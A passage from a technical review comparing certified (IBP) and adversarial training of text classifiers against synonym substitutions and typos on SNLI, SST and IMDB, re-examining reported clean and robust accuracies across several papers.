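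Suppose that the substitution set of "kid" contains "girl". A perfect reader would answer "entailment" for the first hypothesis and "neutral" for the second, and would fail the robustness test because the correct answer in the test is "entailment" both times. A classifier can pass only by giving the same answer to both, which means it misclassifies the second hypothesis whenever that sentence appears as a real example. Some loss of accuracy is therefore unavoidable with such a set, however tight the bounds or large the network. The classifier has lower accuracy on clean examples if it ignores the difference between the words, and lower accuracy under substitution if it doesn't.

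It is hard to tell how much of the 8 points of accuracy lost to certified training and word substitution comes from this. When Jin and colleagues asked people to label texts before and after an attack, the labels agreed for 92% of short film reviews and 85% of SNLI pairs. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) found a larger effect on MultiNLI, a similar dataset that also covers fiction, speech and other genres. Human accuracy there fell from 90% on the original pairs to 70% on the altered ones. The paper's explanation is that a premise and its hypothesis share many words, and the pair is harder to judge when an attack replaces those words.

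Both figures probably overstate the problem for the 2019 study, because these attacks draw on wider sets of words and the judges saw only variants that had fooled a model. People also disagree about unaltered pairs, and Glockner and colleagues put human performance on SNLI at 87.7%. However, Jia and colleagues justify their substitutions by citing the human evaluation of Alzantot and colleagues, which covered only film reviews, and report no such check for SNLI.

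Clean accuracy can also miss the damage. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on MultiNLI with the random substitutions that *SAFER* uses for certified training. They then ran two attacks. One replaced words with synonyms and succeeded if the model's answer changed. The other replaced one word with an antonym, which usually changes the correct label, and succeeded if the answer stayed the same. These are the results in percent:

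| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Normal | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| BERT | *SAFER* | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| RoBERTa | Normal | 87.7 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| RoBERTa | *SAFER* | 86.2 | 10.0 | 67.2 |

BERT lost almost no clean accuracy, but it became worse at detecting changes that alter meaning. Chen and colleagues partly avoided this by also training BERT to distinguish antonyms. Antonym attacks then succeeded only about 35% of the time, but the success rate of synonym attacks rose from 11% to 26%.

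Certified training with IBP may well have a similar side effect, since moving the vectors of neighbouring words closer together lowers its training loss. Decomposable attention already makes more errors on words whose vectors are close. Glockner and colleagues tested it on pairs of sentences that contradict each other because one word differs, such as "Mexico" in one and "Peru" in the other. Its accuracy was 46.2% when the two words had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.6 (1 means that the vectors point in the same direction), and 20.2% when it was above 0.9. Nobody seems to have run this test on an IBP-trained network.

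### Stronger models and later certificates

The certified networks are far less accurate on SNLI than the best models. *WikiCheck* (2021) lists fine-tuned pretrained models with accuracies of 91.6%, 91.9% and 92.1%. The certified bag-of-words network is 13 points below the last of these on unaltered pairs, but 9 of those points come from using a small network. Large language models can do the task with almost no training examples. In *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024), Llama 3.1 405B scored slightly above 86.8% after seeing one example of each label.

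At the other end of the scale, a classifier can do surprisingly well without reading the premise, because the crowd workers' choice of words often gives the label away. *Reading Why* (2026) reports 64.8% for a simple word-count model that sees only the hypothesis. The certified accuracy of 72.7% is therefore much less impressive than it would be if ignoring the premise meant guessing among three labels. (The word-count model has no guarantee against substitutions, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.)

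Few certified results on SNLI have followed, apart from those in papers on word embeddings and adversarial training, which later sections cover. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports one set, obtained by testing every variant within a limit on the number of replaced words. If m words are replaceable, each has at most v options and the limit is r, there are at most C(m, r) × v^r variants, where C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r of the m words. With eight replaceable words, six options each and a limit of four, that makes 70 × 6^4, or about 91,000.

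They sampled 200 test pairs and checked two normally trained models, BERT and a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. The share of pairs with a certificate, in percent, was:

| Budget | BiLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 43.1 | 28.6 |
| 2 words | 23.1 | 12.0 |
| 3 words | 17.5 | 7.6 |
| 4 words | 15.4 | 6.4 |

Some of these percentages are not possible with 200 pairs, so the final counts probably leave out some pairs. The check is exhaustive, so it gives exact robust accuracy instead of a lower bound. BERT has the higher clean accuracy, 90.5% against 84.4%, but is less robust at every budget. BERT was the more robust model on short film reviews, so pretraining doesn't protect a model on every task.

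The few certificates at a budget of four may not be strong evidence of BERT's robustness either. Checking all the variants of a certified pair took an average of 0.04 seconds, while finding a harmful variant of the other pairs took 3.17 seconds, so the certified hypotheses probably had very few replaceable words.

Yang and colleagues drew their synonyms from a different source than Jia and colleagues, so the two sets of percentages can't be compared in detail. Still, a normally trained model that fails on most pairs after a single replacement is clearly much less robust than one that withstands any number of replacements on 72.7% of the pairs.

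Other work on certification has mostly used single texts. *SAFER* covers IMDB and Amazon reviews, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) covers IMDB and Yelp. *CluCERT* measures certified accuracy on SST-2, news articles and school mathematics problems. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* and *S-GBT* also define their task as labelling one sequence of words. There appear to be no new certified results on SNLI from 2025 or 2026, so the 2019 networks are still the main evidence on how much IBP training reduces accuracy when the input is a pair of sentences.

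## Certified and adversarial training checked by enumeration on SST

In 2019, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind tested every allowed variant of single sentences from SST, so their robust accuracies are exact. They also included adversarial training, which Jia and colleagues had considered too slow for IMDB. When an attacker may replace up to three words with synonyms, certified training gives 3.3 points lower clean accuracy and 1.9 points higher robust accuracy than adversarial training. With up to three typos instead, its clean accuracy is 4.8 points lower and its robust accuracy is 47.3 points higher.

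### Networks and training

The task is two-class SST. The word-level network is small to keep the bounds manageable. It has 100 filters, each spanning five consecutive words, followed by a ReLU. The network averages each filter's output over the sentence, and a linear layer turns the 100 averages into scores. The GloVe word vectors stay fixed during training.

All networks except the normally trained one train with a budget of three. Data augmentation adds a random variant of each sentence. Adversarial training adds a variant found by HotFlip, an attack that uses the network's gradient to estimate which replacements raise the loss most, without running the network on each one. In both cases the altered sentence has half the weight in the loss. Certified training ends with a weight of 0.75 on the upper limit, so it emphasizes the worst case more than adversarial training does. Some of the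 difference in clean accuracy may come from this weighting rather than from the bounds.

### The enlarged convex hull

With a budget of three, the region that replaces the box has the corners x, x + 3d₁, x + 3d₂ and so on, where x is the original sentence, written as one long list of numbers, and each d is the change that a single replacement makes to it. The region is the convex hull of these corners, meaning all their weighted averages. It includes every sentence with up to three replacements, because

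x + d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = ⅓(x + 3d₁) + ⅓(x + 3d₂) + ⅓(x + 3d₃)

For a sentence with fewer replacements, x takes the remaining weight. The number of corners grows only with the number of single replacements, so no SST test sentence needs more than 49 corners at the word level, whatever the budget.

The hull can be much tighter than a box. For example, if a score depends on 20 words, each with one synonym that lowers it by 0.1, three replacements can lower the score by 0.3. The hull gives the same figure, since every corner lowers the score by 3 × 0.1. A box allows all 20 words to change and gives 2.0. The hull is less exact when the words differ in importance. If one of the synonyms lowers the score by 0.4, the true worst case is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6, but the hull counts the most harmful replacement three times and gives 1.2. The box gives 2.3.

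In the SST network the budget helps less than in this example, because each filter covers only five words. The limits for each five-word group allow three replacements within that group, and the interval arithmetic in the later layers lets every group reach its limit at the same time. If a group has only one replaceable word, the hull triples the change from replacing it, although the word can be replaced only once.

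However, the hull also improves on a box by leaving out combinations of coordinates that belong to no real word, as in the example of "good" and "fine". This probably matters a lot here, because the word vectors are fixed and training cannot shrink the boxes.

### Up to three synonyms

These are the word-level results on the test set, in percent:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Robust accuracy | Substitution loss |
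|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 | 10.4 |
| Data augmentation | 85.4 | 72.7 | 71.6 | 13.8 |
| Certified | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 | 5.2 |

Synonym substitution lowers accuracy half as much after certified training as after adversarial training, but certified training's lower clean accuracy offsets most of that benefit. Adversarial training does not reduce clean accuracy.

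Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an attacker supplies a share q of all inputs and finds a harmful variant whenever one exists, while the rest are ordinary sentences. The certified network then makes fewer errors overall only if 1.9q > 3.3(1 − q), which means more than 63% of inputs must be attacks, a rate few applications face.

The gain of 1.9 points, or about 35 of the 1,821 test sentences, is also uncertain. If the two networks had been tested on separate samples of that size, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. Using the same sentences for both makes the comparison more precise, but chance differences between training runs make it less precise.

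Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, found a similar gain in robust accuracy with a smaller loss of clean accuracy. They used the same word-level design and let the attacker replace up to two words with synonyms and delete up to two stop words, such as "the" or "is". Intervals can't handle deletions, because these change the length of the sentence, so their method searches for harmful deletions with HotFlip and uses interval bounds only for the synonyms. Compared with training that used HotFlip for both, this method lowered clean accuracy from 80.8% to 80.2% and raised robust accuracy, again checked by enumeration, from 68.3% to 70.2%. The gain in robust accuracy is also 1.9 points, but the loss of clean accuracy is 0.6 points instead of 3.3. Some of the difference may be because the attacker could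 replace fewer words with synonyms.

### How little is "only little difference"?

Huang and colleagues write in their abstract that their certified models show "only little difference" in clean accuracy. Compared with normal training, certified training lowers clean accuracy by 3.1 points for synonyms and 5.6 points for typos. On AG News, a set of news articles they tested with up to two typos, it lowers clean accuracy by 1.9 points.

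These drops look larger as error rates. With synonyms, the certified network misclassifies 18.3% of ordinary sentences, up from 15.2%, which is about 20% more errors. The increase is 28% for typos on SST and 18% on AG News. Elsewhere the paper describes the change as "moderate deterioration", which fits these figures better.

The drop is still small compared with the 8 points on IMDB, where the attacker can substitute any number of words and the reviews are much longer. It is also about as large as the differences between implementations of the same network. The normally trained word-level network of Zhang and colleagues reached 82.4%, 2.4 points below the figure in the table and 0.7 above the certified network's. A three-point difference is therefore informative only when both networks come from the same study.

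Huang and colleagues also chose their architectures on the development set for a reasonable trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and they note that deeper networks would have had higher clean accuracy but looser bounds. The drop would probably have been larger against a baseline chosen for clean accuracy alone.

### Up to three typos

The character-level network reads letters instead of words. A typo replaces a letter with one particular neighbour on the keyboard, such as "seen" with "sern". These are the results for up to three typos, in percent:

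| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Data augmentation | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| Certified | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

Adversarial training has the highest clean accuracy and, when measured with HotFlip, the highest robustness. Enumeration shows that almost two thirds of the sentences that withstood HotFlip can be misclassified after at most three typos. HotFlip overstated the robustness of the adversarially trained network by 49.1 points and that of the normally trained network by 26.2. The error was largest for the network trained against HotFlip, which suggests that this network learned to withstand the variants HotFlip tends to find rather than typos in general.

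With synonyms, HotFlip overstated robustness by only 0.7 to 2.2 points. The difference is partly due to the number of variants. The longest SST test sentence has 205 letters that can change, which gives

1 + 205 + 20,910 + 1,414,910 = 1,436,026

variants with zero, one, two and three typos. This is 280 times the maximum of 5,136 for synonyms. A search that tries a few variants per sentence covers a much smaller part of this space, both when it trains a network and when it tests one. Certified training covers all of it at once.

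The trade-off is therefore much better for typos. Under the same assumptions, certified training makes fewer errors overall than adversarial training once 9% of inputs are attacks.

The number of variants is only part of the explanation. On AG News, two typos allow up to 260,282 variants, 50 times the maximum for synonyms on SST, yet adversarial training reaches a robust accuracy of 81.6%, compared with 87.1% for certified training. News articles are longer than review sentences, so two typos remove less of the evidence. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) reports the same effect within SST-2. Sentences that its network classified correctly under every single-character edit averaged 109.5 characters, and the others averaged 93.2.

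Typos also do more damage than synonym substitutions. Many words have no synonym in the list, and a synonym usually carries much the same sentiment. But any letter can change, and three typos can hit the three most important words in a sentence. A normally trained model therefore loses 69.5 points to typos and only 15.0 to synonyms, so robust training has much more to gain against typos.

The certified character-level network loses just 1.1 points to typos, while the certified word-level network loses 5.2 to synonyms. A likely reason is that the character vectors are trained along with the rest of the network. Training can move neighbouring keys closer together, whereas the word vectors can't move. (Huang and colleagues also tried fixed counter-fitted vectors, which made the word-level bounds tighter.)

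Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that certified training can greatly reduce clean accuracy even with far fewer variants. They allowed one typo and one swap of two adjacent letters, which makes roughly 42,000 combinations for a sentence of 205 letters. Training with interval bounds alone lowered the character-level network's clean accuracy from 77.0% to 58.8%, not far above guessing, but raised its robust accuracy from 23.0% to 47.0%. The 18.2-point drop in clean accuracy is more than three times the drop with the larger set of typos.

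Presumably the shape of the region is to blame. To withstand typos, the network has to treat neighbouring keys alike. Almost any two letters can be adjacent in a sentence, so to keep the bounds for swaps tight, it would have to treat nearly all letters alike, and then it couldn't read. When Zhang and colleagues searched exhaustively for the worst swap and used intervals only for the typo, clean accuracy was 70.2%. (The robust accuracy of this network is unclear. The results table gives 48.7%, but the improvement printed beside it implies 38.7%.)

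### Bound slack, with and without certified training

For the certified word-level network, certified accuracy is at least 8.3 points below the clean accuracy of the normally trained network. Certified training lowers clean accuracy by 3.1 points, and substitutions lower accuracy by another 5.2. Any slack in the IBP bound would widen the gap. Huang and colleagues plot the certified accuracies without listing the values, but they report that IBP proves about as many sentences robust as enumeration does for the certified character-level network.

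Abad Rocamora and colleagues give figures for networks that weren't trained with IBP. They trained character-level networks on SST-2 with a method that limits how strongly each layer can amplify a change, and measured that strength in three different ways. Then they checked every insertion, deletion or replacement of a single character, both by enumeration and with IBP. These are the results in percent, with each network named after the mathematical norm used for the limit:

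| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Certified accuracy with IBP | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞-norm | 63.95 | 39.68 | 33.94 | 5.74 |
| 1-norm | 69.69 | 45.22 | 19.00 | 26.22 |
| 2-norm | 69.95 | 48.78 | 16.06 | 32.72 |

The most robust network has the lowest certified accuracy, so ranking these networks by what IBP can prove would reverse the true order. The slack comes from a single linear layer, because Abad Rocamora and colleagues run every variant up to the averaged filter outputs and draw the box only there. The box combines the lowest value of one filter with the highest value of another, even if no single variant produces both. They couldn't test whether certified training would remove this slack, because their edits allow up to 33,742 variants per sentence, and all of them would have to pass through the first layers at every training step. The keyboard typos of Huang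 and colleagues allow at most 206 variants for a single change.

A better attack can come much closer than HotFlip to the exact accuracy. On the same three networks, Charmer, an attack published in 2024, gave accuracies within 0.04 points of the exact figures. But that was with a single edit, and no exact figures exist for two. At larger budgets, accuracy under an attack can level off while the exact accuracy keeps falling. This happened with HotFlip in the synonym experiment, where enumeration continued to find sentences that the network got wrong as the budget grew.

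As on SNLI, the main benefit of IBP on sentences this short is saving computing time, and it doesn't always do that. For single edits on SST-2, Abad Rocamora and colleagues found IBP slightly slower than testing every variant, because each variant still had to go through the first layers. IBP saves more time with three synonyms, where at most 49 corner points replace 5,136 complete runs, but a small network can manage even that many runs.

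Someone who needs a guarantee against three synonym replacements can therefore train adversarially and test every variant of each sentence. On SST, this gives 85.0% clean accuracy and an exact guarantee for 74.6% of the sentences. Certified training can guarantee at most 76.5%, with 81.7% clean accuracy. These figures apply only to the synonym list of Huang and colleagues. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) tests tighter bounds on SST-2 and also limits the number of replacements, but it builds its substitution sets in the same way as Jia and colleagues.

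## Adversarially trained and gradient-penalised models on the same tasks

Adversarial training can use the same synonym sets as certified training without computing any bounds, so comparing the two shows roughly how much the bounds reduce clean accuracy. In published comparisons for a convolutional network on IMDB, the difference ranges from 1 to 8 points. A newer approach penalises limits on the network's derivatives, and its results suggest that a model can be made robust without losing clean accuracy. But the two papers behind these results measure robustness by accuracy under attack and don't report how many reviews can be certified.

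### Searching the convex hull

Gradients describe small changes, but replacing a word is a jump from one vector to another. Dong and colleagues' method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), therefore lets each word's vector move continuously within the convex hull of the vectors for the word and its synonyms. In the toy example, the hull of "good" and "fine" is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.4), and every point on it scores 1.0. The corner (0.6, 0), which made the IBP proof fail, is not on the line.

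Training repeats three steps for each text:

1. Give every member of a word's substitution set a number, and use softmax to turn these numbers into weights that add up to 1. The weighted average of the vectors replaces the word's own vector.
2. Adjust the numbers in ten gradient steps, so that the network's output moves as far as possible from its output on the original text.
3. Update the network and the word vectors so that the original text gets the right label and the altered text gets nearly the same output. The loss for the difference between the outputs has a weight of 4, and the normal loss has a weight of 1.

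Most points in the hull do not correspond to any word. An attacker can write "good" or "fine" but not an equal mixture of the two. Step 2 therefore also penalises the entropy of the weights, −Σ w ln w, which is 0.69 for weights of 0.5 and 0.5 but only 0.06 for 0.99 and 0.01.

Dong and colleagues tested this penalty on IMDB with PWWS, a greedy attack that starts with the words that matter most to the prediction. Adding the penalty raised the CNN's clean accuracy from 80.6% to 82.2% and its accuracy under attack from 61.6% to 75.7%. Training against inputs that can't occur thus seems to lower both accuracies.

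An IBP box contains many more such inputs than the hull does. When Dong and colleagues projected the word vectors onto two dimensions, the hull covered an average of 29.2% of the box's area. The difference is far larger in the full space, because the hull of nine word vectors has at most eight dimensions, while the box can extend in all 300.

Like other adversarial training, ASCC gives no proof.

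### ASCC beside IBP

Dong and colleagues used the same substitution sets and the same kinds of network as Jia and colleagues, and took over their IBP results for the genetic attack. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Task and network | Training | Clean | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | Normal | 87.2 | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| | IBP | 81.0 | 75.0 | 69.5 |
| | ASCC | 81.7 | 78.2 | 76.2 |
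| IMDB, LSTM | Normal | 88.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| | IBP | 76.8 | 64.7 | 59.6 |
| | ASCC | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 |
| SNLI, bag-of-words | Normal | 80.1 | 28.8 | 15.4 |
| | IBP | 79.4 | 75.0 | 72.1 |
| | ASCC | 77.2 | 76.3 | 75.1 |
| SNLI, attention | Normal | 82.6 | 30.2 | 9.0 |
| | IBP | 77.1 | 73.7 | 67.9 |
| | ASCC | 76.3 | 74.5 | 72.8 |

ASCC has the higher accuracy under attack in every comparison. Its clean accuracy is much higher than IBP's only for the LSTM, and is lower than IBP's on SNLI.

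The table also supplies two clean accuracies that were missing from the 2019 study. The IBP-trained LSTM is 4.2 points less accurate than the CNN on unaltered reviews, so a little under half of its 10-point deficit under attack has nothing to do with the attack. On SNLI, IBP training costs the attention network 5.5 points and the bag-of-words network only 0.7. (The bag-of-words network lost 4 points in the 2019 study, where the normally trained version reached 83%.)

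Under PWWS, the IBP-trained CNN scores 69.5%, below its certified accuracy of 74.2%. The two SNLI networks also score below their certified accuracies. The language-model filter probably explains this. Dong and colleagues applied it to the genetic attack but not to PWWS, so PWWS could use words that the 2019 certificates don't cover. Without the filter, the CNN's certified accuracy on development reviews was about 66%, which is consistent with 69.5% under attack.

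Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, measured the filter's effect on SNLI directly. Under the genetic attack, the IBP-trained bag-of-words network had 75.0% accuracy with the filter on and 71.0% with it off.

### Faster attacks and random mixtures

*Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduces an attack, about 20 times faster than earlier synonym attacks, to speed up adversarial training. Like HotFlip, the attack uses the gradient. After a single backward pass, it ranks every synonym of every word by multiplying the gradient at the word by the change the synonym would make to the word's vector. The paper's training method, ATFL, weights the original and altered text equally and penalises differences between the network's scores on the two.

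They did not test ATFL on IMDB. The IMDB figures in later papers come from Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, who also timed the methods. One pass through the IMDB training reviews took these times in minutes:

| Network | Normal | IBP | ATFL | ASCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 1 | 1 | 15 | 2 |
| LSTM | 1 | 48 | 22 | 6 |

The common complaint that IBP is slow is therefore true of the LSTM but not of the CNN.

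Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble, by Zhou and colleagues, also works in the convex hull, but starts from random points. It replaces each word vector with a random weighted average of the word, its synonyms and, with less weight, the synonyms of its synonyms. Gradient steps then move the averages towards more harmful ones, and the network trains on all the points along the way. At test time, the method makes 16 random mixtures of the text and combines the network's predictions for them. This is a form of randomized smoothing, but Zhou and colleagues report only accuracies under attack, not certificates.

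Leaving out the synonyms of synonyms lowered accuracy under the unfiltered genetic attack by 45 points but changed clean accuracy by only 0.1. Using one random mixture at test time instead of 16 lowered accuracy under that attack by 9.4 points and clean accuracy by 0.4. Some of the method's apparent robustness may come from the random mixing itself, which adds noise to the model's scores. An attacker comparing the scores of two nearly identical texts can't easily tell a real difference from this noise, so the search may miss variants that fool the model.

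### What the bounds cost

These three studies give four comparisons with an IBP-trained CNN on IMDB. The differences are in percentage points, and a plus sign means that the other method is more accurate than IBP:

| Study | Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | ASCC | +0.7 | +3.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | ASCC | +3.1 | −0.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Adversarial training with real synonyms | +7.4 | +1.0 |
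| Zhou and colleagues | Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble | +8.3 | +6.2 |

The first row may understate how much the bounds reduce clean accuracy. It shows almost no reduction, but Dong and colleagues tuned every method for accuracy under attack, so ASCC's advantage may appear there instead. The methods in the next two rows are about as robust as IBP under this attack, and their clean accuracy is 3 to 7 points higher. IBP reduced clean accuracy by 8.0 points in the study by Yang and colleagues and by 10.6 in the one by Zhou and colleagues, so a large part of that loss seems avoidable.

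That conclusion depends on the attacks being strong. An adversarially trained network may be less robust than it looks, in which case some of its extra clean accuracy comes from an unmeasured loss of robustness. In the SST experiments, HotFlip overstated robustness to synonyms by at most 2.2 points, but those sentences were short and the attacker could change only three words. The third method in the table was also unreliable. On the LSTM, its accuracy was 35.4% under PWWS and 32.0% under the unfiltered genetic attack, compared with 72.2% and 64.3% for IBP.

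On SNLI, IBP's clean accuracy compares less favourably with that of the other methods for the attention network than for the bag-of-words network. Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble's clean accuracy is 0.5 points above IBP's for the bag-of-words network and 2.9 points above it for the attention network. IBP's is higher than ASCC's by 2.2 points for the bag-of-words network and 0.8 points for the attention network. This pattern is consistent with what is known about the bounds, which softmax attention loosens but adding up boxes, as the bag-of-words network does, doesn't.

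### Growth bound matrices

Bouri and Saoud (2025) use neither attacks nor boxes during training. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, they penalise the network for reacting strongly to any change in its input. A growth bound matrix M has an entry for each output i and input coordinate j. The entry must be at least as large as the size of the derivative of output i with respect to coordinate j, everywhere in the allowed input region. If a set of replacements changes the coordinates by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, output i then changes by at most

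Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|

In the toy example both derivatives are 1, and replacing "good" with "fine" changes the coordinates by −0.4 and +0.4. The growth bound ignores the signs of these changes, so it counts the increase in the second coordinate as a possible loss and allows the score to fall by 0.8, from 1.0 to 0.2. IBP allows it to fall only to 0.6, and the actual score doesn't change. With a threshold of 0.5, only IBP can prove that the model is robust.

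Training minimises

(1 − β) × normal loss + β × sum of all entries of M

This loss does not involve synonyms. For the CNN, the entries are the largest weights, in absolute value, that a filter can apply to each input coordinate. The penalty therefore resembles ordinary weight regularisation, which might explain why it reduces clean accuracy so little.

The formula is a valid bound, but turning it into a certificate for a film review would be difficult, for three reasons.

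The CNN's matrix stops at the pooled filter outputs and leaves out the final layer, which turns them into class scores. With penalised training, the sum of the entries fell from 10,475 to 4,010, a factor of 2.6. If the filter weights and biases all shrank by that factor and the weights of the final layer grew by it, the scores would be exactly the same as before, and so would the model's vulnerability. (Bouri and Saoud also use weight decay, a mild penalty on all large weights, which discourages this.)

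The sum also runs over every word in the review, although max-pooling passes on only the strongest response of each filter. In a 200-word review, the formula adds up the possible effects of all 200 words, even though each response of a five-word filter depends on only five. IBP avoids this problem by taking the largest of the upper limits instead of adding them.

For the recurrent network, a BiLSTM, Bouri and Saoud calculate the matrix only for the last cell in each direction. Replacing a word earlier in the review affects that cell through the stored values, so a certificate would have to track the change through every step in between.

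### Adding the second derivative

*S-GBT*, published in June 2026 by Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, adds a penalty on curvature, meaning how quickly the derivatives themselves change. A smooth growth bound tensor T has an entry for each output i and pair of input coordinates j and k, which limits the corresponding second derivative. The bound on the change in output i becomes

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|

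This bound can't be tighter than the old one, despite the phrase "tighter certified robustness" in the abstract. The first sum alone is already a valid limit, and the second is never negative, so adding it can only loosen the result. Penalising curvature may still help in training, but that needs to be tested experimentally.

A better formula, halfway through the proof, uses the actual gradient at the original text, including its signs, and adds the curvature term to allow for changes in the gradient. In the toy example the gradient is (1, 1) and the curvature is zero, so the predicted change is 1 × (−0.4) + 1 × 0.4 = 0, which is exact. The proof then replaces the gradient with its worst-case limit M, so opposite changes no longer cancel. As it stands, the better formula would not be safe for the CNN, because the gradient jumps when max-pooling switches from one group of words to another,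 and second derivatives don't capture those jumps.

### Has the clean cost vanished?

*S-GBT* compares the methods on IMDB. These are the reported accuracies in percent:

| Training | CNN, clean | CNN, PWWS | BiLSTM, clean | BiLSTM, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.7 | 0.6 | 89.1 | 0.2 |
| IBP | 81.7 | 75.9 | 77.6 | 67.5 |
| ATFL | 85.0 | 63.6 | 85.1 | 72.2 |
| ASCC | 84.8 | 74.0 | 84.3 | 74.2 |
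| Growth bound matrix | 90.2 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 76.8 |
| S-GBT | 79.4 | 80.3 | 88.4 | 86.1 |

The growth bound models are more accurate than the normally trained ones on unaltered reviews and more accurate than the IBP models under attack. On this evidence, growth bound training does not reduce clean accuracy. S-GBT lowers it by only 0.7 points for the BiLSTM but by 10.3 points for the CNN, more than the 8.0 points lost with IBP.

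The first four rows match the 2022 results of Yang and colleagues exactly, so the table combines experiments by different teams. The growth bound models have a half-point advantage over normal training, but the two were implemented separately, and other differences between the implementations could easily explain the gap.

The table also leaves out Yang and colleagues' own method, the best in the 2022 study, which trains word vectors so that synonyms lie close together. It reached 88.1% clean accuracy and 81.1% under PWWS with the CNN, and 87.2% and 79.0% with the LSTM. Its accuracy under attack was higher than that of the growth bound models, by 4.8 points with the CNN and 2.2 with the LSTM.

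#### Which reviews count

*S-GBT* measures its CNN's clean accuracy on the whole test set, but measures accuracy under attack on 1,000 reviews that the model had already classified correctly. The reported accuracy is higher under attack (80.3%) than on unaltered reviews (79.4%) only because of this difference. Multiplying the two gives an estimated accuracy under attack of about 64% for all reviews (0.794 × 0.803).

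The accuracy in the IBP row almost certainly includes reviews the model misclassified before the attack. Yang and colleagues attacked 1,000 random test examples and don't mention excluding such errors. If they had excluded them, IBP's accuracy over all reviews would be 0.817 × 0.759, or 62%, far below the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues proved robust.

Applying the same correction to all three attacks in *S-GBT* gives these accuracies in percent. Like the genetic attack, PSO is a search that improves a population of variants.

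| Network | Attack | S-GBT, as reported | S-GBT, all reviews | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | PWWS | 80.3 | 63.8 | 75.9 |
| CNN | Genetic | 83.0 | 65.9 | 76.0 |
| CNN | PSO | 92.3 | 73.3 | 75.9 |
| BiLSTM | PWWS | 86.1 | 76.1 | 67.5 |
| BiLSTM | Genetic | 85.6 | 75.7 | 67.8 |
| BiLSTM | PSO | 92.4 | 81.7 | 67.6 |

With the correction, IBP becomes more accurate than S-GBT for the CNN, both on unaltered reviews and under every attack. For the BiLSTM, S-GBT remains clearly more accurate.

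Some of the S-GBT figures are uncertain. The CNN's PWWS result is printed as 80.3%, but the improvement printed below it implies 82.0%, and the discussion of the training settings gives the CNN a best result of 86.1%. Even 86.1% would come to 68% of all reviews, well below IBP.

It is less clear which reviews the growth bound row counts. Bouri and Saoud's 2025 paper refers to 1,000 randomly sampled test examples, which suggests all reviews, but *S-GBT* reprints the row under its own narrower definition. If the narrower definition applies, both networks have about 69% accuracy under PWWS, which is 7 points below IBP for the CNN and about 1 point above it for the BiLSTM. The growth bound models have high clean accuracy under either definition.

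#### Which words the attacker may use

The attacks on the newer models probably don't use the same synonyms as those on the older ones. Yang and colleagues applied the usual limit of eight counter-fitted neighbours within a fixed distance in all their experiments. Both newer papers state this limit too, but they also say that PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet and PSO from HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into basic units. Neither paper reconciles the two descriptions.

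The results suggest that the experiments used different word lists. In the 2022 experiments on IMDB, no model's accuracy under PSO is more than 1.8 points higher than under PWWS. Accuracy under PSO is 7.5 to 8 points higher than under PWWS with growth bound matrices, and 6 to 12 points higher with S-GBT.

If PWWS and PSO did use their own word lists, they could try words outside the sets that IBP covers and miss harmful words inside them, so accuracy under these attacks would not be an upper limit on robust accuracy for the IBP sets. The genetic attack, which uses counter-fitted vectors, gives the fairest comparison. Under this attack, the CNN scores 76.6% with growth bound matrices and 76.0% with IBP, a difference well within sampling error even if both were measured on all reviews. The BiLSTM scores 77.8% with growth bound matrices and 67.8% with IBP.

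Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) give a good reason to test with words outside the defender's synonym list. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, they object that IBP, ASCC and Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble all assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms, although a real attacker could use others. Accuracy can drop sharply under a broader attack. Dong and colleagues report 70.2% accuracy for BERT with ASCC under the genetic attack on IMDB, but Bouri and Saoud list only 19.4% under an attack that considers up to 50 neighbours for each word. Training that doesn't use a synonym list could have an advantage here, but the 2026 table can't test this because its models did not all face the same attacker.

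#### How many reviews are certified

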